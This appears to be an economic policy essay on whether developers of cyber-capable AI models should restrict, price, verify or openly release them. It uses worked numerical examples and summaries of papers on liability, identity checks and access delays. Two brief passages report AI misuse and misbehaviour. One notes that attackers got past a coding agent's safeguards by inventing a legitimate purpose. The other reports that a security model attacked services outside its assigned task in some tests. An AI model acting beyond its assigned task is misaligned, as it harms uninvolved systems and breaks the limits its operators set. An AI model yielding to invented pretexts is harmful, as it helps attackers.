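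In the example, the best charge per use is 2h − 90. If h is 60, the charge is 30, half the harm, and the owner sells the best number of uses, which is 30. If h is 30, the charge is −30, so the government would have to pay the owner 30 for every use, even though every use does harm. Few governments would do that. Competition would solve the problem more simply. At the same h, several competing sellers that were each liable for the full harm would set a price of 40, the serving cost plus the harm, and sell 60 uses in total. Full liability is therefore a better policy when closed models compete than when one firm alone has a capability.

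Another reply was that Buchanan's problem is real but small. In 1984, Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann used representative figures to estimate both effects. They concluded that the gains from less pollution would usually far exceed the losses from lower output, so a regulator could reasonably ignore monopoly when setting the tax. Fullerton and Metcalf's own results are less favourable to regulation. Their model adds a tax on wages, which already discourages work. A limit on pollution discourages work further by raising prices, which reduces what wages will buy. With plausible figures, they find that monopoly worsens this effect and reduces the net benefit of the limit.

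Barnett's version also lets the polluter clean up its production instead of just producing less. This matters for AI because the owner can add safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost 5 per use and reduce the harm from 30 to 10. With no liability, the owner has no reason to pay for them. With full liability, spending 5 per use saves it 20 in damages, so it adds the safeguards and sells 37.5 uses. Welfare rises from 1,687.5 to about 2,109, although sales fall. The owner adds the safeguards once it bears more than a quarter of the harm. A share of 30 per cent gives welfare of about 2,235, because the owner adds the same safeguards but cuts its sales by less than under full liability. Partial liability may therefore be enough to make a model safer without greatly reducing its use.

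At present, the owner bears part of the harm mainly through damage to its reputation. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American security think tank, notes that safeguards are left to each firm's discretion. It recommends clarifying liability by statute in advance, supporting a market for AI insurance, requiring more disclosure, and using government purchasing to reward safe products. The liability and insurance measures would raise χ directly. Government purchasing works through customer demand, and CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do. But customers mainly want protection from harm to themselves. A bank has much more reason to pay for a model that does not leak its records than for one that refuses to help somebody else attack a hospital.

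CNAS also gives a reason not to rely on monopoly as a safety measure. If one provider becomes too big to fail, the government may lose its power to protect the public from that provider's decisions. But the paper acknowledges that a decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI.

### Evidence from oil and electricity

Buchanan's argument doesn't settle which effect is larger in practice. Oil is a good test because a cartel, OPEC, holds output down and the product does serious external harm. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares actual production from 1970 to 2021 with estimated production in a competitive market, using yearly costs and capacities for virtually every oil field in the world. It estimates that market power kept carbon dioxide emissions about 67.7 billion tonnes lower, equal to three years of current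 oil consumption. If a tonne does $250 of damage, the avoided damage is worth $4,073 billion, substantially more than the economic loss from high prices and misplaced production. If a tonne does less damage, the benefit is proportionally smaller.

The electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland is a smaller example. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examines 1999, when the market was restructured and new environmental rules took effect. Firms that could influence the price reduced their emissions by about 20 per cent compared with other firms and with their own past. Changes in cost account for roughly two thirds of the fall and market power for the rest, so attributing the whole fall to market power would overstate its effect about threefold.

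Evidence from the cement industry supports Buchanan's warning about the remedy. Asker and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Fowlie and others examined a scheme that caps emissions and lets firms trade permits. The study found that some ways of handing out the permits could leave society worse off than no regulation if they ignored market power.

The oil study also found an effect missing from the one-seller example. When OPEC holds back its cheap oil, costlier fields elsewhere replace some of it, and these tend to emit more per barrel. Market power therefore reduced the number of barrels but made the average barrel dirtier. In oil, the fall in volume mattered far more.

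The balance could be different in AI. If an owner restricts a well-guarded model, some of the people it excludes may switch to an open model whose safeguards they can remove. In the example with h = 30, selling 45 uses instead of 90 prevents harm of 1,350. If 15 of the 45 excluded uses moved to an open model and did harm of 60 each, they would undo two thirds of that reduction. Such switching becomes more likely as open models get closer to the frontier.

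Oil that stays in the ground today may still be extracted later, and Asker and colleagues point out that the cartel mainly affects how quickly emissions enter the atmosphere. The measured gaps of a few months between closed and open models suggest that an AI developer's control is also temporary. But a delay may be worth more for software flaws than for oil, because maintainers can use it to repair the flaws before attackers get a model that could exploit them.

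### When some uses do far more harm than others

The example's most important assumption is that every use does the same harm. In reality, most users of a dual-use model do little or no harm, and a few do a great deal. A single price excludes the people who would pay least, who are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

Suppose that only 18 of the 90 uses are harmful and that each does harm of 150, so the average is still 30. The effect of monopoly now depends on how much the harmful users would pay:

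| Who the harmful users are | Harm under the sole owner | Welfare, sole owner | Welfare, free diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyers who would pay most | 2,700 | 337.5 | 1,350 |
| Spread evenly among all buyers | 1,350 | 1,687.5 | 1,350 |
| The buyers who would pay least | 0 | 3,037.5 | 1,350 |

If the harmful users are those who would pay least, such as teenagers trying out attacks for fun, a high price keeps them all out. If they are well-funded criminals who expect large ransoms, they all buy the model at 55 and the price excludes only harmless users. Monopoly then does worse than free diffusion, even though average harm is above 22.5, the threshold for monopoly to do better in the earlier case. An owner that knew which 18 users were harmful could exclude only them and do better than with any single price.

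The example also ignores benefits to third parties. If a use prevents harm as well as causing it, h should be the harm caused minus the harm prevented. Suppose each use causes harm of 30 but also prevents harm of 30, because defenders find and repair flaws in software that other people rely on. Net harm is then zero, and the best number of uses is 90. An owner that is liable for the harm and gets no credit for the repairs will sell only 30 uses. Liability would make the owner too cautious here even if it did not restrict sales to raise the price.

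Three further assumptions also limit how far the figures apply, though they matter less. The first is that the owner charges everyone the same price. A firm that could charge each buyer a different price would sell more. The second is that harm rises in proportion to use. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, cutting use from 90 to 45 might reduce the risk by much less than half. The third is that welfare includes the harmful users' own gains, which many people would refuse to count. Leaving those gains out would weaken the case for free diffusion, since it gives all the harmful users access.

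### Commercial reasons to restrict and to open

An AI developer can gain more from its release decision than the price of each use. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a private laboratory maximises its profit from a release policy minus χ times the discounted harm. A laboratory that bears all the harm therefore counts the harm that wider defence would prevent. But it ignores other benefits to outsiders, such as privacy, independent auditing and competition, unless it can profit from them.

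A developer that restricts access to a model profits partly from subscriptions. It also gains customers who depend on the hosted model because they have built their work around it, data about how people use it, and influence over the products other firms build on it. The paper stresses that these rewards remain whether or not restriction gives defenders any useful time. A developer that collects them, and loses nothing when restriction prevents defensive work, may restrict more than is good for society even if attackers can't get a substitute faster than defenders can.

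Openness can be profitable too. A free model draws in developers who write tools for it, and it may become the standard that other products have to fit. It can also undercut a rival. A company that earns its money from advertising, for example, can give away a model similar to one its competitor sells access to, damaging the competitor's main business at little cost to its own. Meta defends releasing its open-weight Llama models on commercial as well as safety grounds. It reports that developers can run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that it benefits from wide adoption.

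A developer that would earn little from selling its model is the most tempted to publish the weights. In the invented market, suppose a second developer could make a total profit of only 100 from selling its model, because the leader has most of the customers. If it instead publishes the weights, it gains 2 from each of 90 uses through sales of its other products, or 180 in all, which is 80 more than it would make by selling. If each use does harm of 60, the total harm is 5,400, while the users gain 4,050. The developer would publish too freely because strangers bear the harm, which is also why a sole owner with a very harmful model sells too much.

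Other companies have their own interests. A cloud provider can earn money by running either open or closed models. A business customer may care more than the developer does about being able to switch suppliers. Firms' public positions on openness may therefore reflect how they make money, and none is a reliable guide to what is best for everyone else.

### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

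Knowing an owner's motive would not show whether its current restrictions are right. At h = 45, a seller that cares only about profit restricts access by exactly the right amount. The motive matters more for predicting what the owner will do later. If the model becomes more dangerous, an owner concerned about harm will restrict it further, but a purely commercial one will leave its sales at 45.

The decision to keep a powerful model closed is weak evidence of the developer's motive, because both motives lead to it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that chooses how open to make a general model, which another firm then adapts. Openness improves the developer's reputation and lowers its running costs, but reduces its revenue from access. Without regulation, the developer tends to close its model fully as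 performance improves, even when reputation is worth a lot, because a strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences without the other firm's improvements. A weaker model may be partly open, since more firms will then adopt and improve it. This fits Google's practice of releasing less capable open models alongside its best closed ones.

The result does not completely separate the motives. In the model, releasing openly costs the developer more when performance is higher, and Qiu and colleagues include managing safety risks in that cost. The model therefore includes some concern about safety, but only as an expense to the developer. The developer's profit does not include harm to strangers, yet the developer still closes its strongest models. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 is thus not enough to establish the company's motive.

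Giving up revenue seems to be better evidence, but an owner can restrict sales considerably and lose little profit. In the example, a monopolist that cuts its sales by a third, from 45 to 30, raises the price from 55 to 70, and its profit falls by only 11 per cent, from 2,025 to 1,800. Favourable news coverage might be worth more than that. Larger sacrifices are more convincing. If the owner sold only five uses, its profit would be 425, and it would be hard to explain the decision as a way of raising the price.

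Whom the owner admits is a more useful sign of its motives. An owner concerned about harm would turn away a suspicious buyer who pays well and admit a volunteer maintainer who pays nothing, while an owner interested only in this year's revenue would do the opposite. But the two may make similar choices, since free access for respected maintainers is good publicity and a scandal over a criminal customer is expensive.

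An owner's terms of access may help show whether it restricts a model for safety or for profit. Limits on writing exploits reduce harm, whereas a long minimum contract protects revenue and does nothing for safety. Whether the owner relaxes its terms when a substitute arrives is weaker evidence. Once dangerous actors have an adequate open model, a safety-minded owner has less reason to withhold its own, but a commercial owner has also lost its market power and will probably relax its terms too.

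The best evidence would be records of what happened after the owner's decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists what a review of a release should collect, including how long defenders take to turn access into tested patches, how many maintainers the programme covers, and how often the provider refuses legitimate security work. The review should also record whether refused users move to other services. Without such records, the paper argues, nobody can distinguish a real head start for defenders from privileged access that never produced protection. A purely commercial restriction might still do well on these measures, but outsiders have little reason to believe an owner that claims a safety benefit and keeps no record of it.

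The same paper recommends that owners write down in advance what would make them reconsider their restrictions. It suggests triggers such as new foreign open weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy the promised defences. An owner that changed nothing after one of these events would have to explain what harm the restrictions were still preventing.

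## Price or identity: two ways to choose who gets access

An owner that restricts a model can choose whom to admit by what they will pay or by who they are. Pricing costs less to administer, because buyers decide for themselves whether access is worth the price and the owner needs to know nothing about them. But it favors the people who value access most, and an extortion gang may value it more than a volunteer who repairs free software.

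### What a price can and cannot do

When every use does similar harm, a price works well without anyone having to find out who the buyers are. In the earlier market, each use costs 10 to serve and does harm of 30, so a price of 40 leaves only the 60 uses that are worth more than the serving cost and harm combined.

The same method fails when a few users do most of the harm and would pay the most. Suppose 90 defenders value access to a model at 20 each, while ten attackers value it at 50 each and cause harm of 300 each. The example counts neither serving costs nor the attackers' own gains. Average harm is 30 per user, so an owner following the usual advice would charge 30, and only the attackers would stay.

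Now suppose the owner can check applicants instead. The check costs 2 per applicant, stops 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of defenders.

| Policy | Defenders served | Attackers served | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 20 | 90 | 10 | 1,800 − 3,000 = −1,200 |
| Price of 30 or 50 | 0 | 10 | −3,000 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everyone, then charge 20 | 85.5 | 1 | 1,710 − 300 − 200 = 1,210 |

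No single price does better than withholding the model, but an identity check does much better. With the other figures unchanged, the check still beats withholding if it stops only about half of the attackers, or if it wrongly rejects as many as 72 per cent of the defenders. Stopping one attacker is worth as much as serving 15 defenders.

One attacker in ten still passes the check, so withholding is better once each attacker does more than 1,510 in harm. A check is therefore a reasonable safeguard against ordinary extortion, but a poor one against a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

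The owner may not want to run the check. Without it, the owner sells to all 100 people at 20 and earns 2,000. With it, the owner sells to 86.5 people and pays 200 for the check, so its profit falls to 1,530. Society gains 2,410 from a check that costs the owner 470. Since the check prevents harm of 2,700, the owner gains from running it only if the owner would otherwise bear more than about 17 per cent of that harm.

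### Charging each buyer its full value

The sole owner in the earlier market limited the harm unintentionally, and only because it charged everyone the same price. With price discrimination, the owner charges different buyers different prices. It can charge the most eager buyer almost 100, the next slightly less, and so on until a use is worth only the 10 it costs to serve. It then sells 90 uses, as many as under free diffusion, and its profit doubles from 2,025 to 4,050.

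When each use does harm of 45, this lowers welfare from 1,012.5 to zero, because the owner's gain of 4,050 equals the harm to other people.

However, price discrimination makes liability work better. If an owner liable for all the harm could charge each buyer exactly what a use is worth to them, it would sell every use worth more than the serving cost plus the harm, which is the best number of uses. At a harm of 30, it would sell 60 uses instead of 30. Buchanan's objection to taxing a monopolist therefore does not apply in this case.

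No real seller knows what every buyer would pay, but cruder methods also increase use. Suppose the owner keeps its price of 55 and adds a cheaper plan open only to the remaining buyers, such as students. The most profitable price for that plan is 32.5, which adds another 22.5 uses.

Knowing who the users are doesn't by itself make an owner more careful. In the screening example, an owner that could recognise the ten attackers could turn them away, but it could also raise its revenue from 2,000 to 2,300 by charging them 50 instead of 20.

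### Subscriptions, credits and prices for risk

Developers mostly charge either per token or by the month. Suppose a security firm would pay 10 for its first scan of the month, 9 for its second, and so on down to 1 for its tenth, and each scan costs the developer 1. If the developer charges per scan, its most profitable price is 6, at which the firm buys five scans and the developer makes a profit of 25. If the developer sells a monthly subscription with unlimited scans, it can charge up to 55. The firm runs all ten scans, and at that price the developer makes 45. The subscription increases both productive use and profit, but if each scan does some harm to outsiders, it also doubles the total harm.

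The two fees also exclude different people. A maintainer who wants to check one release a year may find a subscription too expensive. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts would prefer a subscription, because each further attempt is free until the account reaches its usage limit.

Free credits give access to people whom any ordinary price would exclude. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access to Daybreak, its programme for verified security work. Google offers selected scientists six months' free use of its Gemini 4 models Carbon and Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026). A maintainer who could pay only 5 for access may prevent harm worth hundreds to other people, so a subsidy can be well worth its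 cost. It is also a form of price discrimination, since the developer gains users who would have paid little and does not have to cut the price for anyone else.

Under risk-based pricing, the provider would use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to judge how dangerous each request was, and would charge more for the dangerous ones. This works only if attackers make different requests from defenders. Suppose 30 of the 90 defenders are penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission and so make the same requests as attackers. The other 60 make only ordinary, harmless requests.

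If the provider raises the price of risky requests from 20 to 40, the testers leave, the attackers stay, and welfare falls from −1,200 to −1,800. If it raises the price above 50, the attackers leave too and welfare rises to 1,200. Nobody is then buying risky requests, so the provider could have had the same result by refusing them.

The provider can do better by serving ordinary requests without a check and checking only the people who want to make risky ones. Forty people apply, at a total cost of 80. The check admits 28.5 testers, who gain 570, and one attacker, who causes 300 in harm. Total welfare is then 1,390, compared with 1,210 when the provider checks everyone.

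A surcharge may be more useful against repeated attempts to get round a refusal, which honest users have less reason to make. If the first refused attempt cost one cent and the price doubled each time, the twentieth would cost over $5,000. But an attacker could open a new account after every few attempts, so the provider would still need to know who its customers were. The provider would also have an incentive to label too many requests dangerous, because it would earn money from each one.

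### Checking who the user is

The argument for verified access starts from requests whose danger depends on who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model given only the text has to refuse both or answer both. Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker can invent one, as the group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 did.

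Under Wybitul's proposal, the provider sorts sensitive answers into categories and decides what proof a user needs for each. For moderately risky material, an identity check might be enough. Commercial services charge less than $2 per user for this check, which leaves a record for investigators. For the riskiest material, the provider could require an existing professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate. Whenever the model produced an answer in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials. If they were insufficient, the system could refuse and explain which credential was missing. If the classifier was unsure about the category, the system could answer but keep a fuller log.

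Providers could use such a system to answer requests that they now refuse. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement because legitimate users can either verify themselves or accept the refusal as before. He adds that safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough, but that condition is demanding. If the provider in the penetration-tester example starts by refusing all risky requests, every attacker who passes the check does harm that the refusal would have prevented. The check must then stop about 84 per cent of attackers, rather than half, to be worthwhile.

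Providers could also require verification for questions that models now answer freely. This would make it harder to split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones, but it would inconvenience everyone else who asks them. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. That figure understates the burden on people such as virologists, who would face the check all day. A similar rule for computer security might affect far more queries, since so many people use AI to write and repair code.

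Wybitul's paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test any of this. Its most original idea is to store each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model, so that an attacker who disabled that part to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. A simpler option is to train a separate model for each level of access, but this becomes impractical with dozens of categories. Another is to have a second program screen the answers.

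Differential access applies similar reasoning to whole models. The developer admits fewer people to more dangerous models, and gives priority to defenders who can use them safely and whose work protects many others. Pricing can't set this priority, because a customer's bid doesn't include the benefit to strangers, but reviewers can take that benefit into account. OpenAI lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community among the things it considers for Daybreak.

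Daybreak combines separate models with different levels of refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company gave its models requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of verified access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. One request was for a tool to read a browser's saved cookies without triggering the operating system's permission prompts, which would be useful to both thieves and security testers.

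Admission to Red therefore makes a very large difference. But the test measures how often the models comply, not how well OpenAI's reviewers tell defenders from attackers, so the 90 and 5 per cent in the screening example are still assumptions.

### What verification costs

Mistaken refusals were a serious problem before the tiers existed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification prevents some of these refusals, but reviewers can also mistakenly deny a legitimate applicant access altogether.

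OpenAI accepts applications for Daybreak Red only from businesses and other organisations, so independent researchers have no regular way to get access. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, but OpenAI may still refuse them. Wybitul points out that credentials available only in some countries would shut out qualified researchers elsewhere, and suggests manual approval for them. A small hospital might gain protection without applying, because Axios names IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the firms that may build OpenAI's models into their security products.

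Verification also links a real name to every request. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and the danger seems greater in security work, where a log of someone's requests may show which of their systems have unfixed flaws. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's data. Customers with zero data retention must set up additional safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

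Checking a customer's identity also does not prevent mistakes by the model. According to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch developers, GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked services outside its assigned task in 5.51 per cent of cases in one of OpenAI's tests, so even an honest customer could have caused harm with it. The rate for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07 per cent.

### Prices and rules for the restricted models

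Judging by 2026 list prices, developers appear to rely on identity to keep dangerous users out. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | Paying customers |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 12.50 | 75 | Any Daybreak Red organisation |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 20 | 100 | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval |
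| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | 2 | 10 | Selected cyber defenders, then trusted partners |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November | 2 | 10 | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, after 30 November | 4 | 20 | The same |

The GPT-5.6 Cyber prices come from OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* takes the newer model's prices from OpenAI's documentation, and TechSpot gives Astra's prices. Google's initial terms appear in TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and its later terms appear in TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10*.

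*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release thirteen days after the restricted one. Google extended access from a selected group to the general public without changing the price, so price cannot have kept the public out. The later price increase only ended an introductory offer.

GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI built it from. The difference is too small to deter an attacker, so it doesn't work as a charge for risk. A project that used ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $300 with GPT-6 Cyber and $150 with Astra. The extra $150 might matter to a volunteer, but it would hardly matter to a gang that expects a large ransom.

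Red customers can also use Astra with fewer refusals at the ordinary price. The Korean post reports that this version of Astra scored 42.4 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Astra solved more problems than GPT-6 Cyber on another test, by the security company Irregular. A malicious customer who had passed the check could therefore avoid most of the supposed charge for risk by choosing Astra. GPT-6 Cyber's higher price more likely reflects the cost of specialised training for a small market, or what security firms will pay.

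Google's prices don't reflect how dangerous its models are either. The same project would have cost $30 with Carbon at the introductory price, a tenth of the GPT-6 Cyber figure. Yet Google reports that Carbon scored 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym with its guardrails off. Each company ran its own tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that Carbon is only a tenth as capable. Prices per token can also be misleading, because Carbon uses more tokens than its sister model Argon.

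Eligibility rules restrict access far more than price does. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. It forbids customers from reselling their access, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the small number of initial customers to fear of misuse. Anthropic was even more selective with Claude Mythos Preview in April. It gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was adding tiers that more users could apply to join.

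### Scarce computing power or risk?

A developer may also limit access because it has too few processors. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing this with Mythos. Anthropic said safety was its only reason.

Scarcity and risk should lead developers to restrict access in different ways. A developer short of computing power can raise its price or limit each customer's usage, and it has no reason to reject a stranger who pays more than an approved customer. A developer worried about misuse would reject that stranger even if its processors were idle. It would also restrict particular functions, such as writing exploits, that need no more computing power than harmless work of the same length. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber fits a concern about misuse. Its pricing also shows some signs of scarcity, since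 the GPT-5.6 Cyber page lists double the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, whatever they contain.

The short list of those with access to Mythos may reflect concern about safety, a shortage of computing power, or both. A developer that can sell all its computing power through other models gives up little revenue by withholding one. Withholding it is therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than it would be if the developer had computing power to spare.

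Scarcity also makes it more important to choose users by identity. Suppose the provider in the screening example has room for only 50 of the 100 people who want access. If it auctions the places, the ten attackers outbid everyone and defenders get the other 40, so welfare is −2,200, which is lower than when there was room for everyone. A lottery admits five attackers on average, and welfare is −600. If the provider first checks all 100 applicants and then holds the lottery among those who pass, welfare is about 615.

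## Whom a restriction delays

An identity check affects only people who have to ask the provider for access. An attacker who steals the weights or downloads a comparable open model never faces the check, while a volunteer maintainer whom the provider rejects may have no alternative. A restriction could therefore delay defenders more than attackers. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026, revised in October) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model.

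### Three groups and four policies

The model divides users into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act mainly when a capable AI model is easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that each protect their own systems.

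A laboratory that already has a dual-use model chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets the weights later
- safeguarded open weights, published with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove
- minimally restricted open weights, published with few safeguards or none

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute at the yearly rate λS and defenders at the rate λD. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 and 0.70, which mean average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Nobody has measured either rate. In the model, each side puts more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to it or the search is easier, which might make attackers faster. An extortion gang expects a ransom and is willing to use a stolen account, while a small water utility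 earns nothing extra from better security and has to stay within the law.

The model has no separate term for defenders whom a provider admits after a quick check, as OpenAI does through Daybreak. The closest equivalent is a higher λD.

### How much time each group loses

Suppose someone gets a substitute after T years and then keeps it. With a discount rate of r, access at time t counts for e^(−rt), so the discounted time this person has with the capability is the integral of e^(−rt) from T onwards, or e^(−rT)/r. The wait T is uncertain, with probability density λe^(−λT). Averaging e^(−rT) over all possible waits gives λ/(λ + r), so the expected discounted time with the capability is

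A = λ / (r(λ + r)).

Because λ/(λ + r) rises with λ, sophisticated attackers have more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS > λD. Commey calls this access inversion.

Immediate release would give everyone the capability for a discounted time of 1/r. A restriction reduces that time to A, a loss of 1/(λ + r). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the restriction in this example delays both groups, but attackers lose 0.77 discounted years while defenders lose 0.95. Whether the restriction is worth having depends on how much harm attackers would do in the time they lose and how much defenders would prevent in theirs.

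The model assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. That assumption fits theft and resold accounts, which mostly help attackers, but not a rival's open release, which reaches both groups on the same day. The result above still holds in that case because each group's average depends only on its own rate. A shared release could affect Commey's simulation more, because the simulated harm at any moment depends on which groups have the capability.

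### What release adds by a given date

A government may care more about the next year than about the whole discounted future. After t years of restriction, an actor already has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), in which case release adds nothing. If the capability is worth q to the actor, release adds q·e^(−λt) on average. Actors that find substitutes more slowly therefore gain more from release.

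Commey works through two cases in which release helps attackers more. The table shows both, with his illustrative values over a one-year horizon.

| Case | λS | λD | Value to attackers | Value to defenders | Release adds, attackers | Release adds, defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Attackers are faster but get five times as much use from the model | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |
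| Illustrative values | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.472 |

The first case is the usual argument for control. Most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway, but most attackers would not, so release helps attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. In the second case, attackers would find a substitute faster than defenders, but release still helps them more because the model is much more useful to them.

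With the illustrative values, which side gains more from release depends on the date. Three months after release, attackers have gained more (0.867 against 0.797), because few people on either side would have found a substitute by then and the model is slightly more useful to attackers. After about seven months, defenders have gained more. Two officials could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about release because they have different time horizons.

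Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero, and release gives them almost the full value of the capability over any time horizon.

### When release beats control

Let a be the harm that sophisticated attackers do in a year if they have the capability. Let G be everything else that release gains in a year compared with control, after subtracting its other costs. In the simplest version of the model, harm is proportional to capability. Control then prevents harm of a/(λS + r), since 1/(λS + r) is the discounted time it takes from attackers, and it gives up G/r. Release is better when G/r is larger, which means when

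λS > r(a/G − 1).

As attackers get faster, control prevents less harm but gives up the same benefit, so above some attacker speed release becomes better. Two cases have no such threshold. If G is zero or negative, control is better however fast attackers are. If G is at least as large as a, release is better even if attackers would never have found a substitute.

Restricting the model denies nothing to a state that already has its own equivalent, so in that case release is better whenever G is positive. This assumes that the published model would add nothing to what the state already has.

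Commey gives illustrative values for the terms in G. If the laboratory is considering safeguarded open weights, and a unit of capability does as much harm in attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands, then a is 1.10. Better defence adds 0.606 a year to G, and other benefits such as privacy and competition add 0.260. Opportunistic misuse subtracts 0.211, and the expected loss from copies that nobody can recall subtracts 0.133. G is therefore 0.522, and the threshold is 0.39. The assumed λS of 0.95 is above that threshold, so release is better than control.

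That verdict is fragile, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | G | Threshold for λS | Attackers' average wait at the threshold | Better policy at λS = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.39 | 2.6 years | Release |
| Loss from unrecallable copies doubles | 0.39 | 0.64 | 19 months | Release |
| Opportunistic misuse doubles | 0.31 | 0.89 | 14 months | Release, barely |
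| Attackers do twice as much harm with the same capability | 0.52 | 1.13 | 11 months | Control |
| Defenders get access in 2.4 months on average | 0.24 | 1.25 | 10 months | Control |
| Safeguards deter no opportunistic misuse | 0.14 | 2.45 | 5 months | Control |
| Wider participation adds nothing to defence | 0.11 | 3.17 | 4 months | Control |
| Opportunistic misuse quadruples | −0.11 | None | None | Control |

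The fifth row is encouraging for programmes that verify defenders. If a provider gives defenders access quickly, publishing the weights adds less to defence, and control can be the better policy even though it delays attackers no longer than before.

The measured gaps between closed and open models favour release. If open releases supplied both attackers and defenders at a rate of 2 a year, roughly what recent cyber estimates imply, the threshold would be 0.82 and attackers would be well past it. But open models could take longer to match a closed model far ahead of the trend, which would favour control.

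Wider participation matters so much in the model because Commey assumes that each extra group of maintainers protects something the others don't, such as a different program, language or type of organisation. He assigns control a defensive reach of 0.18 and open weights a reach of 1. He proves that the case for release strengthens as each participant's contribution grows, unless control already reaches almost as many defenders in practice as open weights do. A stronger case for release lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged.

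Safeguards on a downloadable AI system are useful in the model even if a skilled user can remove them, because they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the effectiveness of defensive work by only 13 per cent. If the other values stay the same, they are worth including unless misuse is little more than half its assumed level. The 62 per cent figure may be too high, however, because an unskilled attacker can download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

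### The simulation and its ranges

To compare all four policies, Commey replaces the proportional harm function with a curved one, in which harm rises more than proportionally with the capability gap between attackers and defenders. He then chooses a range for each uncertain input, spreads 2,048 points through the ranges by a fixed rule, and finds the best policy at each point. In the October revision, safeguarded open weights are best at 43.6 per cent of the points, a defender-first window at 31.3 per cent, controlled access at 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights at 6.8 per cent.

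The July version varied eleven inputs and repeated the calculation with narrower and wider ranges. The revision varies two more inputs: the size of the other benefits of openness, and the extra loss from publishing weights with minimal restrictions instead of safeguards.

| Version and ranges | Safeguarded weights or a defender-first window | Controlled access | Minimally restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
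| October, standard ranges | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| July, standard ranges | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| July, narrow ranges | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| July, wide ranges | 53% | 30% | 17% |

The two extreme policies are best at 7 per cent of the points with the narrow ranges and 47 per cent with the wide ones. The share rises because the wide ranges include more extreme conditions, some of which suit extreme policies, and not because anything about AI differs between the two rows.

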